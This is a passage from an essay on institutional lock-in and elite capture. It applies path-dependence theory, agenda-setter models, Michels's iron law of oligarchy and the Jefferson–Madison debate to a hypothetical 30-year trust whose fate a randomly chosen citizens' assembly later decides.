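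The analogy with institutions fails in other ways too. Draws from the urn are random, but the founders' first choices are not, and trustees and campaigners can see which way things are going and try to change it. An assembly with enough authority could reverse many earlier choices at once, the equivalent of removing half the red balls. Balls stay in the urn forever, whereas staff retire and people forget why a rule seemed important. Page also has a version for this, in which each added ball disappears after a fixed number of draws. The urn can settle at any mixture, while an assembly may have to choose between continuing the trust and ending it, with little in between. There is no reason to expect a number similar to the example's 75% for a trust.

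### Whether lock-in is a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people have made too much of lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish outcomes that somebody could have improved from outcomes that nobody could have. If people chose as well as they could with the information they had, they may regret the result, but it makes little sense to call it inefficient. Only the correctable cases matter much, and the two expect these to be rare in markets because anyone who sees that a neglected option is better can make money by backing it. Patents and capital markets allow investors to wait for the reward.

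Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. In the usual story, this layout got an early lead, typists learned it, and better layouts could no longer compete. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that a clearly better layout lost. Jean-Philippe Vergne points out that scholars still disagree about whether the keyboard and the VHS video recorder are acceptable evidence of path dependence.

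Pierson replies that knowing about an unavoidable mistake may not help a policymaker much, but it can still explain why a society turned out as it did. He thinks the argument about markets has considerable merit for products, but much less for institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution or sell shares in it. The markets in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument also need property law and courts, so they can't explain how a country gets good institutions in the first place.

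The plan for the example trust could fail even if nobody made a mistake, so the argument about error mostly doesn't address the problem. Suppose AI shares were the best investment anyone could have identified in year 1. The founders would have made no error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, but the shares would still make it costly for the assembly to choose less AI.

Their argument helps separate the trust's easier problems from its harder ones. If the trust holds too many AI shares, banks will compete to sell the trustees other investments. The trustees might accept a lower return in exchange for a wider choice in year 30. But no bank can profit by giving the assembly a better way to choose trustees, so a flawed selection process could last for decades even if everyone knew about it.

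### Options that exclude each other

Page objects on more technical grounds that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect where a process ends up.

Even when every option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, one may have such strong advantages that it wins whatever happens early on. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became more attractive as more people bought them, and electric cars sold better than petrol cars at first. But petrol was easy to carry to farms, and most Americans lived in the countryside, so Page thinks petrol would probably have won almost every time if history were rerun. The same may be true of AI shares. If nearly every sensible board would have ended up holding them, different founders wouldn't have left the assembly with a different portfolio.

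Page uses an urn with balls of four colours to show that early events can have lasting effects without increasing returns. Drawing a red ball means adding a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball means adding a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But each draw increases the share of the urn held by that colour's pair, so early draws still affect each pair's final share. An investment team and a tax department might support each other like this, even if neither would benefit from being larger.

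Page thinks the main cause of path dependence is usually that choosing one option hinders others. He imagines a salesperson going door to door with one of two kinds of typewriter. If each sale makes that kind more useful to other buyers and has no effect on the other kind, people eventually buy both, and the order of the sales makes no difference in the long run. But if each sale makes the rival kind less useful, the order can determine which kind people end up with. Limited money, land and time have the same effect, because what one project uses is unavailable to another.

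Suppose the trust is considering a data centre worth 4 units to the public and a forest reserve worth 6 on the same land, and that trying to have both would reduce the total value by 10. The trustees honestly follow a rule of approving any project that adds value, and they can't undo an approved project. If the data centre comes up first, they approve it. They then reject the reserve, because it would add 6 units but reduce the total by 10, and the land ends up producing 4. If the reserve comes up first, the same rule leaves the land producing 6.

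When projects only help each other, the order in which they come up doesn't affect which ones a sensible planner ends up approving. In one of Page's examples, each of three projects loses 5 on its own, but each pair adds 6 when both are built. All three together produce 18 − 15 = 3, so the planner would approve them once the third had come up. Page also notes that history would rarely matter if people could undo their choices at no cost. A trust that held cash and short-term government bonds would therefore narrow the assembly's options much less than one that had spent 30 years building data centres, even if their trustees were equally entrenched, though it would also have earned much less.

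Pierson can answer part of this objection. He defined increasing returns by comparing the benefits of the current path with those of the alternatives, so returns can increase either because the current path improves or because the alternatives get worse. By this definition, Page's example of typewriters that reduce the market for each other also shows increasing returns. Page accepts that QWERTY had increasing relative returns, so part of the dispute is about terminology. But Page's version gives the founders a reason to examine what the trust's decisions would use up, as well as how much the benefits of its current path have grown.

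Page's most hopeful point for the accumulation plan comes from a theorem about processes that move between a fixed, finite number of states. If the odds of each move stay the same and every state can be reached from every other, the starting point stops mattering in the long run. In a hypothetical trust, one group wants to keep investing and another wants to start spending, and each year there is a 2% chance that control of the board passes from one to the other. The investors have about a 65% chance of controlling the board in year 30 if they start in control, and about 35% if the spenders do. After 200 years, the chance is almost exactly 50% in both cases.

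So the founders' choices might lose their influence over MacAskill's 10,000 years and still strongly affect an assembly that meets after 30. The theorem also wouldn't apply to an option that the trust had destroyed, such as keeping an old forest. Its result depends, too, on the odds staying at 2%. If each year in control makes a group harder to remove, as Pierson would expect, the starting point may matter for much longer.

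Processes can also correct themselves. In another of Page's urns, whoever draws a ball adds one of the other colour, and the mixture always returns to about half and half. He suggests that politics sometimes works like this, when one side's success makes its opponents organise. A trust that grew from $1 trillion to $4 trillion would attract a lot of people who wanted to spend the money. Increasing returns theory doesn't predict whether they or the trust's defenders would gain strength faster, which would depend on the case.

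### Rubber concessions in the Congo

The theory implies that rules can keep affecting people long after the organization that introduced them has gone. Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero examined such a case in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021). In the 1890s the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own possession, granted companies the right to extract rubber from large areas in the north. The companies worked through village chiefs and used extreme violence to make villagers collect the rubber.

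Lowes and Montero compared places just inside the old concession borders with places just outside. The borders were largely arbitrary, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand, and a sharp difference at the border today is plausibly an effect of the concessions. They found that people inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. In villages near one of the borders, chiefs inside the former concession were more likely to have inherited their position and less likely to have been elected, and they provided fewer public goods.

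The finding about chiefs is more relevant to the trust because it suggests that a way of choosing leaders can outlast the companies that relied on it by about a century. The finding about wealth is harder to use because killing, hunger and flight could have made families poorer for generations without any lasting change in the rules. Some outcomes were also better inside the former concessions, where people were more trusting and more willing to share income. A trust that buys shares and publishes accounts has very little in common with a regime of forced labour, so the study shows at most that early arrangements can last, not how likely they are to last in a trust.

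Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has questioned the statistics behind studies like this one. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he pointed out that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a thousand villages provide far fewer than a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the villages fall into 20 clusters, each made up of 50 identical villages. The researcher then has only 20 observations. The true standard error is about seven times the one calculated by treating the villages as independent, so a result that looked overwhelming could be due to chance.

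Kelly reanalyzed more than two dozen persistence studies from leading journals, replacing their historical variables with random numbers arranged so that nearby places got similar values. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the modern outcomes better than the historical variables did. He recommended treating such results with caution unless the researchers had tested for this problem.

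Kelly's test shows that researchers have been too confident, but their results could still be true. Comparing villages on either side of a border removes some of the problem, because villages a few kilometres apart share the same climate and are about as far from the capital. But a road or a mission could still affect a whole stretch of villages on one side. Researchers can allow for this by calculating standard errors that take account of distance, and they can also look for evidence of the proposed mechanism. The difference in how villages choose their chiefs is evidence of this kind, but it comes from villages near a single border, so it has some of the same weakness.

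Pierson had already conceded that path dependence is hard to test, because the most interesting cases involve many variables and few examples. Surveying more villages in the Congo wouldn't help much, because they would still share one colonial history. The case for narrowing in trusts and funds therefore rests mainly on the mechanisms. The costs of selling a portfolio or replacing experienced staff are fairly easy to estimate, but it is much harder to measure how far 30 years with the trust would change what people want from it.

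## The view that those who hold the wealth will steer the decision

The assembly that meets in year 30 may face trustees and managers who want a particular decision. On this view, habit and accumulated expertise matter mainly because they help the trustees and managers get that decision.

Inertia and self-interest predict different behaviour. If inertia is the main obstacle, trustees should find most changes hard, even those that would benefit them, whereas self-interest should slow only the changes that would hurt them. Suppose the trustees rewrite the clause on their own pay in year 7, then tell the assembly in year 30 that the deed is too complicated to reopen. Inertia doesn't explain that well. In North's account, organizations also press for rules that suit them, but the writers who stress interests think this pressure can defeat even a reform that has already become law.

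### How leaders become hard to remove

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the German sociologist Robert Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions, whose belief in equality should have made them unusually resistant to rule by a few. He had been an active member of the German Social Democrats for about five years.

Early labour organizations tried hard to control their delegates. Italian farm workers required the head of a league to win four-fifths of the votes and a negotiator to carry a written mandate signed by every member. Some English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot. Michels says these methods fell out of use as the work became more complicated, because chance couldn't be trusted to pick people who understood it. This raises a concern about the example trust, whose assembly is chosen by lot and will have to understand a very complicated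 business within a few months.

In Michels's account, leaders get most of their power from being indispensable. After some years in office they know the law, the finances and the procedure, while the members have other jobs and can't replace them at short notice. Leaders could exploit this by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a dispute with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Resigning strengthened the deputies' position while appearing to submit them to the voters' judgement. The trust's investment chiefs could likewise announce in year 29 that they would leave if the assembly voted to spend the fund.

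Leaders also learned to manage meetings. They knew when to propose a motion, how to word a question ambiguously, and how to obscure a simple matter with technical detail. In some German towns they took turns nominating each other as delegates to party congresses. When they couldn't suppress a new Young Socialist movement, they set up a 12-member committee to guide it and gave the Young Socialists four seats.

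This can happen even when leaders are honest. Michels thought that people who hold an office long enough come to regard it as their own property. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* describes the resulting cliques as having an interest in the organization's survival and growth. Members of a political party might notice that growth had replaced the original aim, but growth is the example trust's official aim for 30 years, so nobody could easily tell loyal trustees from self-interested ones until the assembly met.

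Michels overstated his case when he wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy". *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two permanent parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) still grants that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional officials. Michels allowed that members could replace particular leaders, usually when a rival group was already pushing them out, and he hoped better education would help members keep control. Even a tendency toward oligarchy is a concern here, because trustees who appoint their own successors never face an election or an opposition party.

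### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its partners

People outside an organization can also steer it, especially if it needs their help. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Local interests might have fought a new federal agency, so the TVA ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their county agents, and described this as working through the grass roots. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency in the early 1940s and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

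Selznick called the arrangement co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policy-making to stop them from threatening it. It worked, in that the colleges defended the TVA. But they had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence, and the colleges' allies inside the TVA protected those farmers' interests. Although Congress hadn't told it to, the TVA took sides against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil, and retreated from its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs.

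Selznick distinguished between sharing real power, which organizations tend to do quietly, and sharing only the appearance of power, which they do in public. The example trust might do both. In year 3 it needs the cooperation of two AI companies, so it gives their finance chiefs seats on its investment committee, where they help decide which shares the trust can sell. In year 10 it answers its critics with a public advisory council, which takes up their time but has no vote. The council is somewhat like the advisory commission that OpenAI set up for its nonprofit.

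In *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, a talk on the book's fiftieth anniversary, Selznick (2015) still warned that co-optation could compromise too many of an organization's goals. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal and on "ruthless domination", so the partners the agency invited in may be only part of the explanation. The TVA also needed allies to survive, and a trust with a trillion dollars would need fewer. The trust would still depend on governments for its tax status and on AI companies for information, and both would want something in return.

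### When formal power changes hands

Suppose the founders foresee all this and give the assembly full legal authority over the trust. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a mathematical model of why such reforms can change much less than people expect.

The two economists distinguish the formal power that rules assign from the informal power that groups get from wealth, weapons or good organization. In each round of their model, a small elite and a large public compete to choose the economic policy for that round and the political system for the next. Democracy gives the public a formal advantage, but the elite can buy informal power by lobbying, bribing officials or taking over political parties.

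Citizens could also buy informal power, but in the model they don't, because each has too little to gain. They would have the same problem with the trust, since nobody would spend $1,000 campaigning for a $120 share of it. But if ten firms manage the trust's shares and split the $1 billion a year in fees equally, each firm has $100 million a year at stake.

Let M be the number of people or firms in the elite, u the amount each spends, and φ the power that a dollar buys. Let η be the public's formal advantage under democracy, and ω its luck in organizing itself, which varies from round to round. Without democracy, the elite wins if φMu is at least ω. Under democracy, it wins if φMu is at least ω + η. Each member keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected gain. The prize is the same under both systems, so the elite stops at the same chance of winning in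 both. Each member has to spend η/(φM) more under democracy to reach that chance.

Suppose each of the ten firms spends $50 million a year, and each million buys one unit of power, so together they have 500 units. A reform then gives the assembly a formal advantage worth 200 units. Each firm raises its spending by $20 million, which brings their total to 700 units, or 500 after subtracting the assembly's 200. The reform has cost the firms $200 million a year without changing their chance of winning.

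Over some range, a stronger reform, which increases the public's advantage η, raises the elite's chance of control. A larger advantage means the elite must spend more in every future round of democracy, so it has more reason to win now and change the system. But if η is so large that the elite has no chance without a very expensive campaign, it may give up, and democracy can then last permanently. For some values of η both outcomes are possible, and whether the elite gives up may depend on what it expects to happen.

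Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the case where a political system is harder to overturn than a policy. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets its preferred economic policy even more often than it would without democracy. They call this captured democracy. The equivalent for the trust might be an assembly that meets every ten years, hears evidence in public and votes each time to extend the trust.

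Patience makes matters worse in this model because using wealth to gain power is an investment, and some of the return comes later. This creates a problem for founders who want far-sighted trustees, since trustees who care about the trust's position in 50 years also have more reason to protect it from the assembly.

The model's most striking result, that the elite fully offsets the reform, depends on special assumptions. A dollar has to buy the elite as much power under democracy as without it. If it buys less, the elite offsets only part of the reform. The offset is also no longer exact if each extra dollar spent on influence is harder for the elite to give up than the last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the paper in its background to that year's economics prize as part of the work that explained how institutions persist and change, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't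 measure how much lobbying it takes to undo a reform.

The historical examples are at least consistent with this view. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but landowners kept their plantations and used intimidation, violence and limits on workers' movement to restore much of the old order. More effective reforms took almost another century. In England, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more power, and the reforms that came with it abolished trading monopolies, so the old elite had less to fight for. For the trust, these examples suggest that giving the assembly a vote may do little if the managers' fees still depend on how it votes.

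### Who writes the proposal

If trustees write the proposal, they may not need to spend anything to influence the vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this power using what is now called the agenda-setter model.

Suppose the assembly is deciding what share of the fund to release, and the rest will stay invested. Its median member wants to release 60%, but the trustees want to release only 20%. Only the trustees can make a proposal, and the assembly can only accept or reject it. If the assembly rejects the proposal, the default in the deed applies.

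If the default is 0%, the trustees propose 20%. The median member thinks this is far too little, but it passes because it is closer than 0% to the 60% she wants. If the default is 70%, rejecting the proposal leaves her only 10 points from what she wants. She will accept anything between 50% and 70%, so the best the trustees can get is 50%. On a $1 trillion fund, changing the default in the deed from 0% to 70% therefore moves $300 billion.

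| Default if the assembly rejects the proposal | What the median member will accept | What the trustees propose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 100% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% to 100% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% to 80% | 40% |
| 60% | Only 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% to 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% to 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% to 100% | 20% |

The assembly ends up below 60% by as many points as the default is above or below it, up to a limit of 40. A default of total release therefore gives the trustees exactly the 20% they want, though it sounds like a severe threat to them, because the median member dislikes 100% as much as 20%. Only a default of 60% takes away all their power, and the founders can't know in year 1 that 60% is the right number.

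The calculation assumes that the only question is how much to release, that members vote for whichever result is closer to their preferred figure, and that an indifferent member votes yes. If the median member minded a shortfall twice as much as an excess, then with a default of 70% she would accept nothing below 55%. The calculation also assumes that the trustees know what she wants. If they aren't sure, a proposal of 50% might fail and leave them with 70%, so they would probably offer more. Finally, it assumes that the assembly votes only once. Trustees who can call another vote have less to lose from trying an extreme proposal first. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers uncertain turnout and agenda setters who can exploit a sequence of elections.

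If the assembly can amend the proposal, someone will move to change 20% to 60%. A majority prefers 60% to any other figure, so the amendment will pass whatever the default is. But the trustees may be able to prevent the vote. They want 20%, so if the default is 0%, they would rather release nothing than 60%, because 0% is 20 points from their preference and 60% is 40 points from it. If they decide whether the assembly meets, they won't call it, and the right to amend will leave the assembly with 0% instead of 20%. The assembly therefore also needs a right to meet without the trustees' consent.

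Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that the default matters in practice. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed levy, spending fell back to a fixed level that was often zero or very low. Between 1987 and 1990, a state safety net kept the fallback at or above the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited the districts' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the fallback. Unlike the districts, the trustees would want to spend less, but the threat works the same way.

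### A billion dollars a year

The trustees would also have far more money to spend on making their case than anyone else involved. Even if they spent nine-tenths of their $1 billion in yearly fees on managing the investments, the remaining $100 million would pay for 250 researchers and advocates at $250,000 each, with $37.5 million left for grants, conferences and advertising. By comparison, a national citizens' assembly usually costs a few million dollars to run.

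If the fund grows at 5% a year and the fee rate stays the same, the fees reach about $4.3 billion in year 30. That is roughly the total reported spending on lobbying the US federal government in 2024.

Advertising just before the vote is probably the least effective way to spend the trust's money, because people would recognise it as advertising. The trustees could instead fund 30 years of research on long-term investment. By the time the assembly looked for independent experts, many of those who knew most about the trust would have held its grants or trained under someone who had. These experts could be honest and still know much more about running a fund than about closing one. People who wanted the money spent would have had no comparable funding, because that money was in the trust.

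AI companies would have their own reasons to help the trustees, since releasing 60% of the fund could mean selling $600 billion of the companies' shares. They could pay for a campaign without the trustees asking them to.

### Whether an assembly can resist

Shapiro thinks trying to design a better deliberative body is mostly a mistake. Deliberation requires people to argue in good faith, and no rule can make them do so. Rules that encourage agreement also reward people who hold out. A jury that needs a unanimous verdict may discuss the evidence more thoroughly, but one stubborn juror with time to spare can also wear down the rest. He notes that the British House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its real power in 1911.

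The designers of an assembly can limit it to giving advice, in which case it isn't clear why anybody should listen, or give it real power, in which case people with leverage have a reason to take it over. That reason would be very strong if the assembly controlled a trillion dollars. Shapiro also rejects the idea that strong feelings should count for more, because how far people can act on their preferences depends on how much money they have, and a billionaire's dislike of regulation has much more influence than an ordinary voter's.

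Defenders of citizens' assemblies can answer that most of his examples are elected politicians. He describes centrist Republican senators who were interested in a climate bill in 2009 but backed away when activists threatened to run candidates against them. Nobody can threaten a member chosen by lot like this, because she isn't standing for election. Organisers can also give her balanced briefings and trained moderators, and lobbyists don't know whom to cultivate until the lottery is held.

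Some evidence supports this reply. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to review its electoral system, and they voted 146 to 7 to replace the system that had elected the province's politicians. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, a subject with well-organised campaigns on both sides, and 64% of them backed allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. It would be a little surprising for the Irish assembly's vote to come so close to the public's if campaigners had taken the assembly over.

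But people in power could control what happened before and after the deliberation. In British Columbia, the government required 60% support in a referendum for the change. It got 57.7%, so the old system stayed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". He immediately rejected three of them, and the government weakened others. The convention's members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

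None of these assemblies could carry out its own decision, so they don't really test Shapiro's claim about bodies with binding power. None of them faced an opponent with $1 billion a year and three decades to prepare, either. They suggest that ordinary people can reach an independent conclusion when somebody else runs the process fairly. The trust's founders would still have to decide who runs it, and the default and the right to make proposals might matter more than the quality of the discussion.

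Shapiro would rather have two strong parties compete for votes on programmes that they will have to carry out. For the trust, two teams with separate budgets could draft rival plans for the money and put them to a public vote. If both teams mainly wanted to win, the agenda-setter example suggests that they would move towards releasing 60%, because a plan to release 20% would lose to almost any plan closer to 60%. The trustees would lose their monopoly on proposals, though they could still finance whichever team they preferred.

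### Fiduciary duty and rival holders

In most countries with trusts, trustees have fiduciary duties under the law. They must act for the beneficiaries or the trust's purpose, and they mustn't profit from their position without permission. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself, and the court made him give it up anyway. Courts can also order trustees to repay money and can remove them from office. The example trust's board would run a serious risk of both if it secretly sold shares to its friends at a discount.

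The law is much less useful against the kind of steering the other arguments describe. Fees that the deed allows are legal. Courts are reluctant to overrule a decision that trustees made honestly and carefully, so a board that sincerely believed in continuing the trust could probably propose releasing 20% without breaching any duty. Somebody also has to bring the case, and for a charitable trust this is usually a public official with many other responsibilities, such as a state attorney general in America. The assembly can't sue in year 12 because it has no members yet, while the trustees can usually pay for a reasonable defence with the trust's money.

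Rivalry might limit capture where the courts don't. Suppose the founders divide the $1 trillion among ten trusts with separate boards. Each board has only a tenth of the fees to protect, and if one pays for a campaign to save all ten, the other nine benefit for free. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a larger elite spends less on power and controls policy less often. They add that under more general assumptions the effect could go either way, because each member contributes less but there are more members. The boards would also have staff who could check each other's claims, which would give the assembly another source of expert advice.

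Michels would expect the boards to cooperate when it mattered. The party leaders he studied fought each other bitterly but still showed "a vigorous solidarity" with one another in dealing with the members. Ten boards could set up a trade association and share the cost of opposing the assembly. But each board would have a reason to suggest that the assembly spend the other nine trusts' money first, so their solidarity might depend on whether they could agree beforehand not to do so.

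## The view that institutions can be designed to keep the decision open

Founders who expect institutions to narrow later choices, and expect holders to defend their position, can try to write rules that counteract both. The rules would have to protect the money for 30 years and then make it easy for someone else to take it from the holders.

### Jefferson and Madison

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy its income without owning it. On this view, a generation that left its children with debts they had to pay would be spending what belonged to the children.

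Jefferson used a French table of deaths by age to work out how long a generation lasts. He calculated that half of all people aged 21 or over at any one time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, because most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. At today's death rates in rich countries, the same method would probably give a little over 30 years, about as long as the example trust is supposed to wait.

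One objection is that people who can repeal a law are just as free as people whose laws expire. Jefferson replied that this would be true only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, he argued, factions take over public councils, bribes corrupt them, and representation is unequal. These obstacles make a permanent law hard to repeal, whereas opponents of a temporary law only have to stop its renewal. He applied the same principle to endowments. A legislature could let churches, hospitals and colleges hold land during its own time, but a later legislature could change the land's purpose, even if the donors had meant the gift to last forever.

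Madison admired the idea but doubted that it would work. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), he warned that a government revised so often would lose the respect people have for old institutions, that each revision would breed factions, and that a country might be left with no government if people failed to agree in time. He added that if ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit at everyone else's expense. In answer to Jefferson's point about repeal, he argued that whatever can block a repeal can also block a renewal, so a society could lose laws that most people wanted to keep.

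Madison thought the dead also had some claim on the living. He argued that nature gives the living only the unimproved earth, and that people who benefit from improvements owe something to those who made them. They can meet that obligation only by carrying out the makers' wishes. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people who aren't born yet. But he thought the living shouldn't owe more than they received, and that few of the burdens nations inherit would satisfy that condition.

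The founders of the example trust could use this argument to claim some say over the $4.3 trillion that the assembly inherits, but if they wanted the assembly to choose, carrying out their wishes means letting it choose. Madison's practical objections are a bigger problem. If the deed simply lapsed in year 19, when the fund would hold about $2.5 trillion, every government and AI company with a plausible claim would spend year 18 preparing to fight for the money. An end date is much safer if the founders also settle what happens to the fund afterward.

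### Four ways that institutions change

A deed can come to work very differently even if nobody amends it. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, opens with the example of the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it but never did. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones, and the chamber of aristocrats became a defender of civil liberties.

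The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change. They predict which kind is likely based on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can veto changes and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. The examples in the last column apply these kinds to the trust.

| Kind of change | What happens | Defenders' veto power | Room for interpretation | Possible case in the example trust |
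|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Weak | Little | The assembly dissolves the trust and sets up a public fund |
| Layering | People add new rules alongside old ones | Strong | Little | The trustees keep the deed but accept a small grants programme, which grows |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but circumstances change their effect | Strong | Much | The deed promises the assembly "adequate" funding, and the trustees never raise the amount |
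| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people use them for something else | Weak | Much | New trustees decide that "the benefit of humanity" includes cash payments |

Drift is the kind of change most likely to help the trustees, because it requires no action from them. If "adequate" funding means $50 million in year 1 and prices rise by 3% a year, the same sum will buy only as much staff and research in year 30 as about $21 million bought in year 1. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party benefited from drift when people moved to the cities and it declined to reallocate parliamentary seats to match. The votes of its rural supporters came to count for more without any change in the rules.

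Conversion helps whoever gets to interpret the rules. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak equal employment commission, but officials and civil rights groups used court cases to make it part of one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. In France in the 1980s, employers exploited ambiguities in laws meant to strengthen trade unions and set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions. Vague wording about the trust's purpose might therefore help either the assembly or the trustees, depending on which of them interprets it.

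Displacement would usually help the assembly most, although trustees with the power to amend the deed could displace the assembly itself. Layering would have more mixed effects. A small grants programme would give the trust some experience of spending money that it would otherwise lack in year 30. But the trustees could add a consultation period, then an expert review, then a rule that the assembly must respond to the review, until the assembly had hardly any time left to deliberate.

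Mahoney and Thelen also describe "parasitic symbionts", who exploit an institution for private gain while depending on it to survive. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land documents to people who trusted the official ones, and politicians let them continue. As forgeries spread, people had less reason to trust any document. Such actors do best where vetoes are strong and enforcement is loose. A board would have both advantages if it could block any amendment and decide for itself what "keeping the decision open" required. It could then collect fees in the name of that purpose while neglecting it.

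The two conditions suggest that founders should write precise rules where the trustees will interpret them, and keep broad language for the assembly. Vetoes are harder to design, because a strong veto that protects the money from raiders in year 10 also protects the trustees from the assembly in year 30. The deed could end the trustees' veto when the assembly first meets. But the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia argues that people who control the timing of reform may be able to channel, delay or prevent gradual change, so the trustees shouldn't choose the date of that meeting.

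Mahoney and Thelen support their scheme with case studies, which show how each kind of change can happen but not how often the predictions hold. Both conditions can also change over 30 years, since people fight over vetoes and interpretations.

### Fixing some rules to keep others open

If founders want an assembly to be free to decide how to use the wealth in year 30, they have to stop other people from deciding in year 12. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. A society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

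A limited lock-in may not stay limited. In his post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the periods keep doubling, the first five add up to 310 years, although nobody planned for more than 10 at the start. The point of no return could come long before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely.

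MacAskill thinks reflection could build up in the same way. A country leading in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needed longer, and extend the pause. A global convention might have a month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI, and produce a temporary one that lasted a year. Each step is much easier to agree on than a pause of several decades, and people can decide later how long to continue, with better information than they have now. If this works, the result is the halfway stage he calls viatopia.

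A commenter on the post objected that increasingly long conventions could just as well describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The commenter also pointed out that the two cases aren't really parallel. Leaders who want power in year 1 still want it in year 10 and can use each gain to make the next, whereas people who reflect may change their minds, including about whether to keep reflecting.

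Who grants each extension of the trust probably matters more than how many extensions there are. Suppose extensions last five years at most, and a newly chosen assembly votes on each one. If each assembly has a one in five chance of ending the trust, the trust has about a 26% chance of surviving six votes, compared with 80% if a single vote settles the next 30 years. This assumes that the votes are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same trustees briefed every assembly. Frequent votes make it harder for the trust to continue through habit alone, but they also make it more likely that one hasty assembly will spend the money.

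In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorize it. He cites Jefferson as an early supporter of the idea. The period could also be measured in "subjective" time, he suggests, with a law expiring once computers had done a certain amount of work. This would make sense if AI packed decades of change into a few years. But someone would have to measure that work, and trustees who controlled a lot of the computing could bring the expiry date forward or delay it.

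His main precedent is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The precedent is encouraging, but Intelsat's members were governments that could bargain for better terms when the talks began, while many of the trust's beneficiaries won't have been born when the founders sign the deed.

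### Adapting liberal institutions instead

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that markets and democracy already do much to keep the decision open, and that people who worry about the far future have underestimated both. Marx correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and pushing down wages, but he didn't foresee how elections, trade and the welfare state would respond. Goldstein and Salib expect these institutions to keep correcting mistakes in ways that nobody can predict in detail.

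Their case for democracy relies partly on error correction. Voters can remove the people in charge when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know the best policy in advance. This ability is more valuable when the future is uncertain and bad rulers could last longer. The example trust has no such mechanism before year 30. If its beneficiaries noticed in year 8 that the trustees were performing badly, they would have to persuade a court or wait another 22 years.

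Goldstein and Salib doubt that the long reflection is compatible with a free society. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. Spending those 200 years preparing for change on that scale would require holding back growth, which might take bans on AI development and settling space. If the long reflection only means arguing about values while life goes on, they think liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

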